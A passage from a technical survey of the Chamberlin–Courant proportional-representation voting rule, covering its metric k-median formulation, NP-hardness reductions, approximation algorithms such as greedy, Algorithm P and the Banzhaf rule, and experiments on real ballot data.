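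The winning committee stays the same. Each voter contributes exactly one distance, the one to her representative, so every committee's total rises by n(m − 1)/2. In the four-voter election, the constant is 1.5 and every total rises by 6. The total is now 6 for {a, b}, 8 for {a, c} and {b, c}, and 10 for the other three committees.

Computer scientists had used the same device before. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) describes a 1999 construction by Guha and Khuller for the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. The construction turns elements into clients and sets into facilities. Each element is at distance 1 from the sets that contain it and distance 3 from the others. These are the natural distances 0 and 1, doubled and then increased by 1. They are metric because any detour between a client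 and a facility has length at least 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Lu and Boutilier write that their version of k-median has no metric interpretation. Strictly speaking, the constant provides one, and it might seem to open the way to the good approximation ratios known for metric k-median. But those ratios apply to the shifted total, most of which may be the constant. Suppose a method guarantees a ratio of α, and let W be the committee it finds and W* the best one. Then

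C(W) + n(m − 1)/2 ≤ α × [C(W*) + n(m − 1)/2].

Subtracting the constant and dividing by the number of voters gives

C(W)/n ≤ α × C(W*)/n + (α − 1)(m − 1)/2.

The last term does not shrink when the best committee is very good. With 101 candidates, the constant is 50. If some committee gives every voter her first choice, the best shifted cost is therefore 50 per voter. With the best known ratio for metric k-median, about 1.736, the shifted cost may be as high as 86.8 per voter, so the average voter could prefer 36.8 candidates to her representative. In the four-voter election, the guarantee excludes no committee, because even the worst has a shifted total of 10, only 1.67 times the best.

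### Any rankings fit some metric

Adding the same number to all of a voter's distances does not change their order. The shifted distances therefore show that, for any set of ballots, there is a metric space in which every voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) states this as a proposition. Munagala and colleagues conclude that assuming rankings come from distances in some metric space does not help in finding better methods for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, because the assumption excludes no elections, including the hardest ones.

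Even ordinary straight-line distance excludes nothing if the space has enough dimensions. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* gives a short proof, due to Bogomolnaia and Laslier, that n dimensions are enough for n voters. Each voter has her own axis, and a candidate's coordinate on it is minus the candidate's position on her ballot, so her first choice is at −1 and her second at −2. The voter herself stands at a point M on her own axis and at 0 on all the others. Her squared distance to a candidate in position p is then

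(M + p)² + a sum that depends only on the other voters' ballots.

Moving one place down her ballot increases the first part by more than 2M, while the second part is at most (n − 1)m². If M is large enough, her ranking alone determines the order of her distances. Another construction needs only m − 1 dimensions. It puts the candidates at the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, and each voter at a suitable point inside.

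Geometry restricts which ballots are possible only when there are few dimensions. For example, three voters with the ballots a b c, b c a and c a b fit into a plane but not onto a line. Even if voters and candidates have true positions in space, the rule adds up ranks rather than the distances between those positions.

### What Borda scores add

Rank distances lack the triangle inequality, but they are more regular than general non-metric distances because each voter assigns each of the distances 0, 1, …, m − 1 to exactly one candidate. Under Borda scoring, no voter can add more than m − 1 to the total, and every voter's distances sum to m(m − 1)/2. In a general k-median problem, one remote client can outweigh all the others, and a client may be equally close to many sites or far from all but one.

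A random committee is therefore never too bad on average. A voter's rank cost is the number of candidates outside the committee whom she ranks above all its members. The k members divide the other m − k candidates on her ballot into k + 1 groups: those above the first member, those between the first and the second, and so on down to those below the last. When the committee is random, all these groups have the same expected size, so her expected rank cost is

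(m − k)/(k + 1),

whatever her ballot looks like. Munagala and colleagues, who count a first choice as 1, write this as (m + 1)/(k + 1). In the four-voter election it is 2/3 per voter, or 8/3 in total, which is indeed the average rank cost of the six committees.

With 101 candidates and two seats, choosing a committee at random gives an expected rank cost of 33, which is lower than the 36.8 that the metric guarantee allows. With ten seats, the expected cost is about 8.3. Random choice has no similar guarantee for general distances. If each client is at distance 0 from one site and a million from all the others, a random set of facilities will usually be terrible.

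Borda scores make it easy to check whether any committee has a total rank distance of 0, which is hard to check for general distances. Each voter has only one candidate at distance 0, her first choice, so such a committee exists exactly when the voters have at most k different first choices between them.

### Hardness when costs are 0 or 1

Kariv and Hakimi proved in 1979 that k-median is NP-hard. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar note that the Chamberlin–Courant rule must then be NP-hard too if voters' costs can be arbitrary numbers. They proved that it is still NP-hard when every cost is 0 or 1, as with approval ballots, and that the same is true of Monroe's rule. They announced the result in *Multi-Winner Elections* (2007), omitting the proof for lack of space, and published a full proof in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*.

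The proof is a reduction from exact cover by triples, a problem already known to be NP-hard. It gives a fast way to translate any instance of that problem into an election with the same answer, so a fast method for the election would also give one for exact cover. An instance consists of a set of n points, where n is a multiple of 3, and a list of triples of these points. The question is whether n/3 of the triples together contain every point. If they do, no two of them can overlap, because n/3 triples have only n places for the n points.

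The translation turns each point into a voter and each triple into a candidate. A voter's cost is 0 for a triple that contains her point and 1 for any other. The committee size k is n/3, and the question is whether some committee has a total cost of 0. For example, with points 1 to 6 and triples A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {4, 5, 6}, the committee has k = 2 members. The committee {A, C} has a total cost of 0, while {A, B} has a cost of 1 because neither triple contains point 6, and {B, C} has a cost of 2 because neither contains point 1 or 2.

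The two answers are always the same. If n/3 triples contain every point, each voter has a member at cost 0, so the total cost is 0. Conversely, if a committee has a total cost of 0, each voter has a member whose triple contains her point, so the k triples contain every point.

The set-cover construction for non-metric k-median works the same way, but using triples makes the proof apply to Monroe's rule too. An exact cover gives each committee member exactly three voters, so it already meets Monroe's requirement that constituencies be equal in size.

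### Hardness with Borda scores

This proof gives each voter several candidates at cost 0, which Borda scoring forbids. As Lu and Boutilier observe, it therefore leaves open whether the original rule is hard. They proved it hard with a reduction from the hitting set problem, which is to decide, given q sets and a number k, whether there are k or fewer elements that include at least one from every set.

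The obvious translation turns elements into candidates and sets into voters, and lets each voter rank the elements of her own set above all others. Suppose there are three elements x, y and z, and three sets:

- {x, y}, whose voter ranks x y z.
- {y, z}, whose voter ranks y z x.
- {x, z}, whose voter ranks z x y.

No single element is in all three sets, but any two elements together hit every set. If a committee hits a voter's set, her representative is at worst the lowest-ranked element of that set, so her rank cost is at most the size of her set minus one. If the set sizes sum to s, a committee that hits every set has a total rank cost of at most s − q, which here is 6 − 3 = 3. One could then ask whether some committee stays within this limit.

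However, a committee can do so without hitting every set. With one seat, electing x gives rank costs of 0, 2 and 1, a total of exactly 3, although x is not in {y, z}. The second voter's loss is small enough for the first voter's cost of 0 to offset it.

Lu and Boutilier prevent this by giving each voter s padding candidates of her own, whom she ranks directly below the elements of her set and above everybody else. In the example, each voter gets six, making 21 candidates. The second voter now ranks y and z first, then her six padding candidates, and x after them. If x is the sole committee member, her rank cost alone is at least 8, which exceeds the limit of 3. With two seats, {x, y} hits every set, and its total rank cost is 1.

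The padding works for every list of sets. If a committee of k members has a total rank cost of at most s − q, every voter's representative must be either an element of her set or one of her own padding candidates, since anyone she ranks lower would have a rank cost above s. A padding candidate can thus represent only its own voter. Replacing each padding candidate who represents somebody with any element of that voter's set, and dropping the other padding candidates, leaves at most k members, who hit every set. Conversely, any k elements that hit every set stay within the limit. The two questions therefore always have the same answer, so the original rule with Borda scores is NP-hard.

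Neither proof applies to small committees, because both require the number of seats to grow with the problem. Procaccia and colleagues point out that with m candidates and a fixed number of seats k, there are at most mᵏ committees to check, which is polynomial in m. With 100 candidates and three seats, there are 161,700 possible committees. They conclude that hardness is a powerful objection for large assemblies even if difficult elections are rare, because no country can wait centuries for a result. The warning is fair, but it does not show that difficult elections occur in practice.

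Skowron and colleagues raise a more likely problem, which is that an electoral commission might announce the best committee it could find, and a losing party might then produce a better one. They suggest that the law could prescribe one method, whose result would be final, or that the commission could publish the ballots and invite anyone to submit a better committee before a deadline.

### Slates of products

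Lu and Boutilier reached the rule from a commercial problem. A company can set up its factory to make three versions of a product and wants customers to be as satisfied as possible. Making one version for everybody would be an ordinary single-winner decision, and making one for each customer would satisfy everyone but cost too much. Lu and Boutilier study the cases in between, such as a city that can afford a few new parks, a pension plan with a short list of options and a search engine with room for ten links. They assume that each person uses only the available option she ranks highest. If satisfaction is the Borda score of that option, the best set of k products is a Chamberlin–Courant committee.

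This reading avoids much of the dispute about parliaments. Products do not vote, so nobody has to decide whether one that appeals to 780 customers should have more power than one that appeals to 220. They also don't need equal numbers of customers, unless the factory can produce only a limited number of each.

Borda scores still assume equal steps between ranks, which can be as doubtful in a shop as in an assembly. A customer who cannot find her first choice may buy her second, or she may leave. Lu and Boutilier allow any points per position, including Borda scores. If only first choices count, the problem becomes easy, because the best slate is the k products that the most customers rank first.

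Their general model replaces the number of seats with a budget. Each product has a fixed cost for setting up its production and a unit cost for every customer who receives it. If all products have the same fixed cost t and the same unit cost u, a budget of B pays for

(B − nu)/t

products, rounded down, and the problem is the Chamberlin–Courant rule again. For example, with a budget of 100,000, a fixed cost of 30,000 and 10,000 customers at a unit cost of 1, the company can offer three products. If unit costs differ, customers can no longer choose freely from the slate, since too many of them might want the most expensive product. The company then has to assign a product to each customer, much as Monroe's rule assigns voters to members.

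### Half the possible satisfaction

A company could simply offer the k products with the highest Borda totals, which is the k-Borda rule. Lu and Boutilier prove that this always achieves at least half of the best possible satisfaction, but in some elections it achieves hardly more than half.

The guarantee of one half follows from the fixed scale. Each ballot contains 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points, so the average Borda total over the m candidates is n(m − 1)/2. The candidate with the highest total has at least this many points and is on the k-Borda committee, so the committee's total satisfaction is at least n(m − 1)/2. The most any committee can have is n(m − 1), when every voter gets her first choice.

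Lu and Boutilier also construct elections that come arbitrarily close to this bound for any k of at least 2. With one seat, k-Borda and the Chamberlin–Courant rule are the same, so there is no gap. For two seats and 100 candidates, their construction has 192 voters in two groups of 96. The first group ranks x first and y last, and the second does the opposite. All voters rank b₁ in position 49 and b₂ in position 50. The other 96 candidates rotate through the other 96 positions, so each candidate occupies each of these positions once in each group.

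| Candidate | Position in first group | Position in second group | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 49 | 49 | 9,792 |
| b₂ | 50 | 50 | 9,600 |
| x | 1 | 100 | 9,504 |
| y | 100 | 1 | 9,504 |
| Each of the other 96 | rotating | rotating | 9,500 |

k-Borda elects b₁ and b₂, the candidates with the two highest totals. Since every voter prefers b₁ to b₂, adding b₂ does not increase satisfaction, and the total is 192 × 51 = 9,792. The committee {x, y} gives every voter her first choice, for a total of 192 × 99 = 19,008. So k-Borda achieves 51.5% of the best possible satisfaction, and this share approaches 50% as the number of candidates grows.

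When positions are worth other numbers of points, choosing the k candidates with the highest totals can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible satisfaction. Lu and Boutilier leave open whether the share can fall even lower. It cannot, because the best committee's satisfaction is at most the sum of its k members' totals. Each of these is at most the highest total of any candidate, and this shortcut always selects the candidate with that total.

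Real ballots have produced much smaller gaps. Lu and Boutilier used 5,738 complete rankings of five candidates from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election. The association was divided into academics and clinicians. Candidates 1 and 3 appealed to one group, 4 and 5 to the other, and 2 was somewhere in between. For two seats, the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects one candidate from each group, {3, 4}, with a total satisfaction of 18,182. Candidates 1 and 3, who are from the same group, have the two highest Borda totals, and their total satisfaction is 17,352, or 95% of the best. Choosing {3, 4} instead gives the other group a seat, but it moves the average voter's representative up that voter's ranking by only about a seventh of a place.

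Lu and Boutilier found similarly small differences in 5,000 Japanese rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Using points that halve with each step down the ballot, they found that the kinds with the highest Borda totals always gave at least 98.6% of the best satisfaction for slates of two, three, five and seven kinds. They suspect that this is partly because options that one group loves tend to be acceptable to the others. In their constructed election, by contrast, each group's favourite is the other group's last choice.

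## 2011 to 2021: How close fast methods come to the best committee

Lu and Boutilier also proposed a greedy rule as a better shortcut than electing the candidates with the highest Borda totals. It fills one seat at a time, each time adding the candidate who most raises total satisfaction. The first seat therefore goes to the candidate with the highest Borda total, but every later choice depends on the members already chosen.

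In the four-voter election, the greedy rule first picks c, whose Borda total is 8. Adding a or b raises total satisfaction to 10, while adding d leaves it at 8, so the rule elects {a, c} or {b, c}. Either committee's satisfaction is close to the maximum of 12, but its rank cost is 2, where 0 was possible.

The loss is two points in both comparisons, which is small relative to 12 but infinitely large relative to 0. The same contrast appears in larger elections whenever a very good committee exists. Suppose there are 101 candidates and the best committee gives every voter her second choice, for an average satisfaction of 99 and an average rank cost of 1. A committee that gives every voter her eleventh choice still achieves 91% of the best satisfaction (90 of 99 points), but its rank cost is ten times as high. A satisfaction guarantee only limits how far down the ballot voters' representatives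 can be relative to the ballot's full length. A rank-cost guarantee would have to become stricter as the best committee improves, which is much harder to achieve.

### Diminishing returns

Lu and Boutilier prove that the greedy rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the best possible satisfaction. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new candidate adds at least as much satisfaction to a small committee as to a larger one that includes all the same members.

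To see why, consider a single voter. If she ranks the new candidate above every member of the larger committee, that candidate becomes her representative in both committees. Her previous representative in the smaller committee was no better than the one in the larger committee, so she gains at least as much in the smaller committee. If she ranks some member of the larger committee above the new candidate, she gains nothing in the larger committee. The property holds for every voter, so it also holds for the total.

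Now let G be the gap in satisfaction between the greedy rule's current committee and the best one. Adding all k members of the best committee at once would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains that these k candidates would bring individually add up to at least G, so one of them brings at least G/k. The greedy rule picks a candidate who brings at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most

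(1 − 1/k)ᵏ < 1/e ≈ 0.368.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher had proved this in 1978 for every quantity with diminishing returns. The proof does not depend on Borda scores, so the guarantee holds for any list of points per position.

The greedy rule did far better than 63.2% on Lu and Boutilier's data. In the psychologists' election, it elects candidates 1 and 5, whose total satisfaction of 17,668 is 97% of the maximum. This committee shares no member with the best one, {3, 4}, because the greedy rule starts with candidate 1, who has the highest Borda total. In the sushi survey, with the same halving points as before, the greedy rule found the best slate of every size up to nine in less than a second. Optimisation software took 13 to 90 seconds for the slate sizes that Lu and Boutilier timed.

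However, 63.2% is a weak guarantee. Skowron and colleagues point out that under it, the average voter might prefer her representative to only about 63% of the candidates, even when another committee would give every voter her first choice.

### Covering the top of every ballot

Skowron and colleagues improved the guarantee with Algorithm P. It searches for a committee that gives as many voters as possible a member near the top of their ballots, and ignores exact positions until the end. The algorithm uses the Lambert function w(k), the number w for which w × eʷ = k. For 10 seats w(k) is about 1.75, and for 100 seats about 3.39.

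1. Compute x = m × w(k)/k, rounded up.
2. Elect the candidate whom the most voters rank among their top x.
3. Set those voters aside, and repeat step 2 with the remaining voters until all k seats are full.
4. Let each voter's highest-ranked member represent her, as usual.

With 1,000 candidates and 100 seats, x is 34. At every step, the remaining voters are those with no elected candidate in their top 34. Their top 34 places are spread over at most 1,000 candidates, so some candidate must be in the top 34 of at least 3.4% of them. After 100 steps, at most 3.4% of all voters have no committee member in their top 34.

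In general, the share of voters left over is at most e⁻ʷ, which equals w(k)/k by the definition of the Lambert function. The other voters have a representative in roughly the top w(k)/k of their ballots. The method therefore achieves at least

(1 − w(k)/k)² ≥ 1 − 2w(k)/k

of the best possible satisfaction. This is 65.1% for 10 seats and 93.2% for 100.

Algorithm P can do badly on small committees because it treats all the top x positions alike. In the four-voter election x is 2, and every voter has c in her top two. Once c has a seat, no voters remain, so the algorithm picks the second member arbitrarily. If it picks d, total satisfaction is 8 out of 12.

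The guarantee improves with the number of seats, which leads to a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of methods that can come as close to the optimum as desired. For a target of 90%, Algorithm P is good enough from 60 seats upwards. For smaller committees, the scheme checks every possible committee, which takes polynomial time because the number of seats has a fixed limit. But this solution is only theoretical, since with 200 candidates and 59 seats there are more than 10⁵⁰ committees to check.

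A more practical advantage is that voters need not rank everyone. If they rank only their top Q candidates, and Q is at most m × w(k)/k, Algorithm P can use Q in place of x. It then achieves at least

(m − Q)/(m − 1) × (1 − e^(−Qk/m))

of the satisfaction that voters would have if each got her first choice. Skowron and colleagues apply this to the Polish parliament, with 460 seats and about 6,000 candidates. Ranking about 30 candidates would be enough for a guarantee of roughly 90%. For the Monroe rule, their corresponding method would need more than 500 names from each voter.

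The same idea helps with the egalitarian variant, which judges a committee by its least satisfied voter. Skowron and colleagues prove that no fast method achieves a constant ratio for this variant on either scale, although the proof for satisfaction needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The difficulty largely disappears if the committee may represent a few voters poorly. With 100 seats, a suitable choice of x gives at least 95% of voters a member ranked in the top 3% of their ballots.

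### No constant factor for rank cost

Skowron and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can keep rank cost within a constant factor of the best, unless P = NP. For general k-median, this holds because such a method would have to find a solution with cost 0 whenever one exists, which is NP-hard. With Borda scores, it is easy to check whether a committee with rank cost 0 exists, so the proof instead makes the difference in cost between good and bad committees so large that even a rough approximation would be enough to distinguish them.

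The proof starts from vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether k points in a network together touch every line. In a triangle with corners x, y and z, two corners touch all three lines, but one does not. The proof assumes there is a fast method that always keeps rank cost within 10 times the best. Each line becomes a voter and each corner a candidate, and each corner gets 29 padding candidates of its own. The voter for the line between x and y ranks x first, y second, then y's 29 padding candidates, then everybody else. The other two voters do the same with their own corners.

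If k corners touch every line, each voter has a member among her top two, so the best total rank cost is at most 3. The method must then find a committee with a cost of at most 30. In such a committee, every voter's representative is either one of her two corners or a padding candidate that belongs to one of them, because anyone else would add at least 31 to the total. Replacing padding candidates with their corners gives at most k corners that touch every line. The method therefore finds a committee with a cost of at most 30 exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

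The same argument works for n lines and a factor of r in place of 10 if each corner has rn − 1 padding candidates. So a fast method with any constant factor would solve vertex cover.

### A committee drawn at random

Choosing the members at random has a better satisfaction guarantee, on average, than Algorithm P. Skowron and colleagues credit this observation to Joel Oren, who told them in 2012 that a random committee's expected satisfaction is at least about 1 − 1/(k + 1) of the best possible. For 100 seats this is 99%, compared with 93.2% for Algorithm P. The researchers saw little reason to pursue the idea because they already had an approximation scheme that did not rely on chance.

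Munagala and colleagues used a random committee as their benchmark, measured by the expected position of a voter's representative in that voter's ranking. They count a first choice as position 1, so the benchmark is (m + 1)/(k + 1), which is 5/3 in the four-voter election.

In some elections, no committee does better than this benchmark. For example, if every possible ballot occurs exactly once, all candidates are interchangeable, so every committee's average position equals the benchmark.

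### From random choice to the Banzhaf rule

A random committee meets the benchmark only on average, and an unlucky draw can be much worse. Munagala and colleagues avoid the randomness by choosing one member at a time. For each candidate, they average the costs of all committees of size k that include that candidate, then elect the candidate with the lowest average. In the four-voter election, the comparison for the first seat is as follows.

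| First member | Total rank costs of the possible committees | Average position per voter |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 2, 4 | 1.50 |
| b | 0, 2, 4 | 1.50 |
| c | 2, 2, 4 | 1.67 |
| d | 4, 4, 4 | 2.00 |

The method fills the first seat with a or b. If it elects a, then b is the best partner, and the result is the optimal committee {a, b}. The greedy rule picks c first because c is the best committee of one. This method avoids c because it takes the second seat into account when filling the first.

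The benchmark is the average over all committees, so for at least one candidate, the committees containing that candidate average no higher than the benchmark. Electing the candidate whose committees have the lowest average therefore preserves the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to each later seat, with the members already elected held fixed. When all seats are full, only one committee remains, and its average position is at most (m + 1)/(k + 1).

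The computer can find these averages without listing the committees. For each ballot, it can count the committees in which a given candidate would represent the voter. The open seats in those committees must go to candidates she ranks lower, and a standard formula gives the number of ways to fill them.

Faliszewski, Lackner, Peters and Talmon had already proposed this method in 2018 as the Banzhaf rule, named after a measure of players' power in cooperative games. They treated candidates as players and committees as coalitions. According to Munagala and colleagues, the 2018 tests found that the method beat the greedy rule in most elections, and the link with random committees explains why it works so well.

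### The greedy rule reconsidered

Munagala and colleagues also prove that the greedy rule itself achieves an average position of at most twice the benchmark, a much better guarantee than before. The earlier proof used only diminishing returns, whereas theirs uses the regular steps between positions on a ballot.

Suppose a voter's representative is in position r. Electing the candidate just above would improve her position by 1, electing the next one up would improve it by 2, and electing her first choice would improve it by r − 1. Added up over all candidates, the possible gains are

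1 + 2 + … + (r − 1) = r(r − 1)/2.

For r = 40 this is 780, and for r = 20 it is 190. The possible gains grow roughly with the square of the current position, so a poor committee is easy to improve. The greedy rule picks a candidate whose gain is at least the average over all candidates not yet on the committee. Differences between voters' positions can only help, because the average of the squared positions is at least the square of the average position.

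Putting these facts together, let R be the average position before a step. If R is still above the bound for the next committee size, the step lowers it by at least

R²/(2(m + 1)).

With 99 candidates, twice the benchmark is 20 for nine seats and about 18.2 for ten. If the average position is 20 after nine steps, the tenth step lowers it by at least 400/200 = 2, to 18 or less, which is within the bound for ten seats. The same calculation works for every committee size, which proves the result by induction.

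The factor of 2 can't be lowered much, because Munagala and colleagues construct elections in which the greedy rule's average position is more than 1.962 times the benchmark. In these elections, each candidate the rule elects is the best choice at the time, but later members take over all of that candidate's voters, so many seats are wasted.

In return, the greedy rule is committee monotone, because the order in which it elects candidates does not depend on the number of seats. The Banzhaf rule requires k to be fixed in advance. Like the exact rule, it drops c in the four-voter election when a second seat is added.

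A committee-monotone method, which never unseats anybody when a seat is added, cannot always match the benchmark. Munagala and colleagues describe elections with two types of candidates, where everyone ranks one type near the middle and the other type near the top or the bottom. A candidate from the middle is best for one seat, while two from the other type are best for two seats. Any committee-monotone method must therefore exceed the benchmark by more than 1.5% for at least one of these sizes, which is a small loss in return for keeping every member.

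### Why the benchmark is hard to beat

Converting these bounds into shares of the best possible satisfaction gives the following guarantees.

| Method | Guaranteed share | 10 seats | 100 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 1/2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Greedy rule, by diminishing returns | 1 − 1/e | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Algorithm P | 1 − 2w(k)/k | 65.1% | 93.2% |
| Greedy rule, by the newer proof | 1 − 2/(k + 1) | 81.8% | 98.0% |
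| Banzhaf rule | 1 − 1/(k + 1) | 90.9% | 99.0% |

Munagala and colleagues state their guarantees for satisfaction scores from m down to 1, but the percentages in the table also hold for scores from m − 1 down to 0.

The Banzhaf rule's guarantee is essentially the best that a fast method can have. Munagala and colleagues consider two kinds of elections. In one, even the best committee has an average position close to the benchmark (m + 1)/(k + 1). In the other, some committee has an average position of at most

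((m + 1)/(k + 1))^δ,

where δ can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1/2, for example, a benchmark of 100 would go with a best average position of at most 10. They prove that no polynomial-time method can tell the two kinds apart unless ZPP = NP. A method that always came substantially closer to the optimum than the benchmark would do exactly that.

ZPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised method can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Every problem in P is also in ZPP, so ZPP ≠ NP is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Most researchers believe both, but no one has proved either.

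The proof starts from a version of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. All the sets have the same size, and either some k of them together contain every element or no k of them contain more than three quarters of the elements. Each element becomes a group of voters and each set becomes a candidate. Voters rank the sets that contain their element near the top and the other sets near the bottom. Many dummy candidates fill the places in between, in random order.

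If k sets contain every element, electing them gives every voter a member near the top. Otherwise, many voters must rely on dummies. Electing more sets reduces the number of these voters but leaves fewer seats for dummies, so those who remain get worse representatives. The two effects cancel, and no mixture of sets and dummies does noticeably better than a random committee. The theorem assumes ZPP ≠ NP, not just P ≠ NP, because the dummies are ordered randomly.

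The theorem applies when the number of seats grows with the election. If there are always ten seats, checking every committee takes polynomial time, so 90.9% does not limit polynomial-time methods. The theorem is also compatible with the approximation scheme, because 1 − 1/(k + 1) approaches 100% as the committee grows.

Metric k-median has no such barrier. The best known ratio, about 1.736, holds however small the optimal total distance is. If patients are one kilometre from their nearest clinic on average under the best choice of clinics, a fast method will find a choice that puts them at most about 1.74 kilometres away on average.

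Adding a constant makes rank distances metric too, so the most advanced method for metric k-median can be used. But when some committee gives every voter her first choice, the resulting guarantee allows an average rank cost of (m − 1)/e, the same as the original 1 − 1/e guarantee for Lu and Boutilier's simple greedy rule from 2011. The newer analysis of the greedy rule gives a better guarantee in this case when there are many seats.

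Munagala and colleagues leave open which natural restrictions on voters' ballots would permit better guarantees.

### Tests on sushi, films and skaters

Worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to how well a method does in typical elections. In *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice*, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013) compared several fast methods with the exact optimum. They used ballots about sushi, Netflix films and university courses, judges' rankings from 48 figure-skating competitions, and three kinds of artificial ballots. Most of the small test elections had 100 voters, 10 candidates and three seats. The skating elections had nine voters, and the course elections had six candidates and two seats.

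The methods included the greedy rule, Algorithm P, the best of 100 random committees, and Algorithm C, which works like the greedy rule but keeps the 15 most promising partial committees at each step instead of one. The table gives each method's average satisfaction as a share of the optimum, over 500 elections for each kind of ballot. "About 100%" means just short of the optimum.

| Ballots | Greedy rule | Algorithm P | Best of 100 random | Algorithm C |
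|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, from 10 kinds | about 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Sushi, from 100 kinds | about 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Films | about 100% | 96% | about 100% | 100% |
| Courses | about 100% | 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| Figure skating | about 100% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Uniformly random | about 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Clustered around five rankings | about 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
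| Urn model (voters copy earlier ballots) | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

These elections were easy, however. Ten candidates and three seats allow only 120 committees, so 100 random draws will often include the best one or something close to it. Borda scores also make high percentages easy to reach. In an election of this size, a single random committee gives voters, on average, 81% of the satisfaction they would have if everyone got her first choice. On the skating ballots, Algorithm P reached 82% by this measure, hardly more than a random draw, while Algorithm C reached 100%.

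On the course ballots, students had named their three favourite courses without ordering them, so each favourite got 3 points and the others got 2, 1 and 0, instead of Borda scores.

The large elections, with up to 10,000 voters and hundreds of candidates, were too big for an exact comparison, so Skowron and colleagues measured each committee's score as a fraction of the score it would have if every voter got her first choice. This ratio barely changed with the number of voters, but it rose with the size of the committee. The best of 100 random committees sometimes beat Algorithm C, but only slightly. Most people had rated only some of the films, so the experimenters filled in the rest of each ranking from similar people's rankings. This may have made the voters more alike than they really were, and a good committee easier to find.

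The fast methods are practical for an election with 10,000 voters, 100 candidates and 30 seats. On an ordinary computer of the time, the greedy rule took 0.4 seconds, Algorithm P took 0.26 seconds and Algorithm C took 19 seconds. The greedy method for the Monroe rule took almost an hour and a half, because it must divide the voters into equal constituencies again for every candidate it tests.

In a later set of tests, Skowron and colleagues shortened the ballots. For 100 films, the methods needed at most the top 3% of each ranking to reach their best results. Small elections with artificial ballots needed the most, about 40%.

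### Similar scores, different committees

A committee with nearly the best score can still have quite different members from the best committee, as the psychologists' election shows. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (Elkind, Skowron and colleagues, 2019) looked for systematic differences. They placed 200 voters and 200 candidates at random points on a plane, had voters rank candidates by distance, and elected 20 members. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of four ways of distributing the points.

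Each distribution was symmetric, so a balanced committee should have about five members in each quarter of the plane. Elkind and colleagues measured imbalance by the variance of the four counts, which is 0 if every quarter has five members.

| Method | Variance across the four distributions |
|---|---|
| Exact Chamberlin–Courant rule | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| RangingCC | 0.91 to 1.02 |
| Greedy rule | 1.02 to 1.13 |
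| Algorithm P | 2.38 to 2.55 |

Algorithm P produced such uneven committees that Elkind and colleagues advise against using it. RangingCC, their simple modification of it, largely solves this problem. It runs Algorithm P with every threshold from 1 up to the usual x and keeps the committee with the highest total satisfaction. Its committees resembled those of the exact rule most closely, which surprised Elkind and colleagues, who had no good explanation.

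The greedy rule spread its members fairly evenly but had a different bias. The candidate with the highest Borda total was always near the centre of the plane, so the greedy rule nearly always chose somebody there. It then avoided that member's neighbours, leaving a ring around the centre with few members. The exact rule doesn't start from the candidate with the highest Borda total, so it can leave the central candidate out, as it does with c in the four-voter election.

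## 2013 onwards: Elections in which the exact winner can be found

Fast methods that only come close are unnecessary when a computer can check every committee. With 50 candidates and three seats, there are

50 × 49 × 48 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600

committees. For 10,000 voters, scoring all of them takes about 600 million look-ups, which is a matter of seconds. With ten seats there are 10.3 billion committees, and the number also grows much faster as candidates join. Going from 50 candidates to 100 multiplies the number of committees by 8 for three seats, but by almost 1,700 for ten.

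Betzler and colleagues looked for features of an election that make the problem manageable whenever they are small. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a feature p if some method solves it in at most

f(p) × (a fixed power of the input size)

steps. The function f may grow very fast, but p must not affect the power. The number of candidates is such a feature, because m candidates form at most 2ᵐ committees of all sizes, or about a million for 20 candidates.

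The exact winner can also be found when there are few voters. Every committee divides the voters into groups that share a representative, so one can try all divisions into k groups and find the best candidate for each group. Nine judges choosing three winners can be divided into three groups in 3,025 ways, however many candidates there are.

### Candidates on a line

Finding the exact winner of a large election requires some regularity in the ballots. The best-studied kind is *single-peakedness*. Ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, in the same order for everyone, so that each voter ranks candidates lower and lower as she moves away from her first choice, called her peak, in either direction. The line might run from left to right in politics or from low to high taxes. Given one candidate on each side of her peak, a voter may rank either one higher.

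Betzler and colleagues report Nicolaus Tideman's claim that most of 87 real elections with ranked ballots are single-peaked. This is surprising under the strict definition. With five candidates, a given ordering of the candidates along a line allows only 16 of the 120 possible ballots, and a single voter who submits any other ballot rules out that ordering.

The following 14 voters have single-peaked ballots on the line a, b, c, d, e. The last five columns give each candidate's rank cost.

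| Voters | Ballot | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a b c d e | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | b a c d e | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | c b d a e | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | c d b e a | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | d e c b a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | e d c b a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose x, y and z are neighbouring committee members, in this order on the line. A voter whose peak is at x or further left ranks x above y, and a voter whose peak is at z or further right ranks z above y. Member y can therefore represent only voters whose peaks lie between x and z, and each member's voters form a block on the line.

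### Building the committee from left to right

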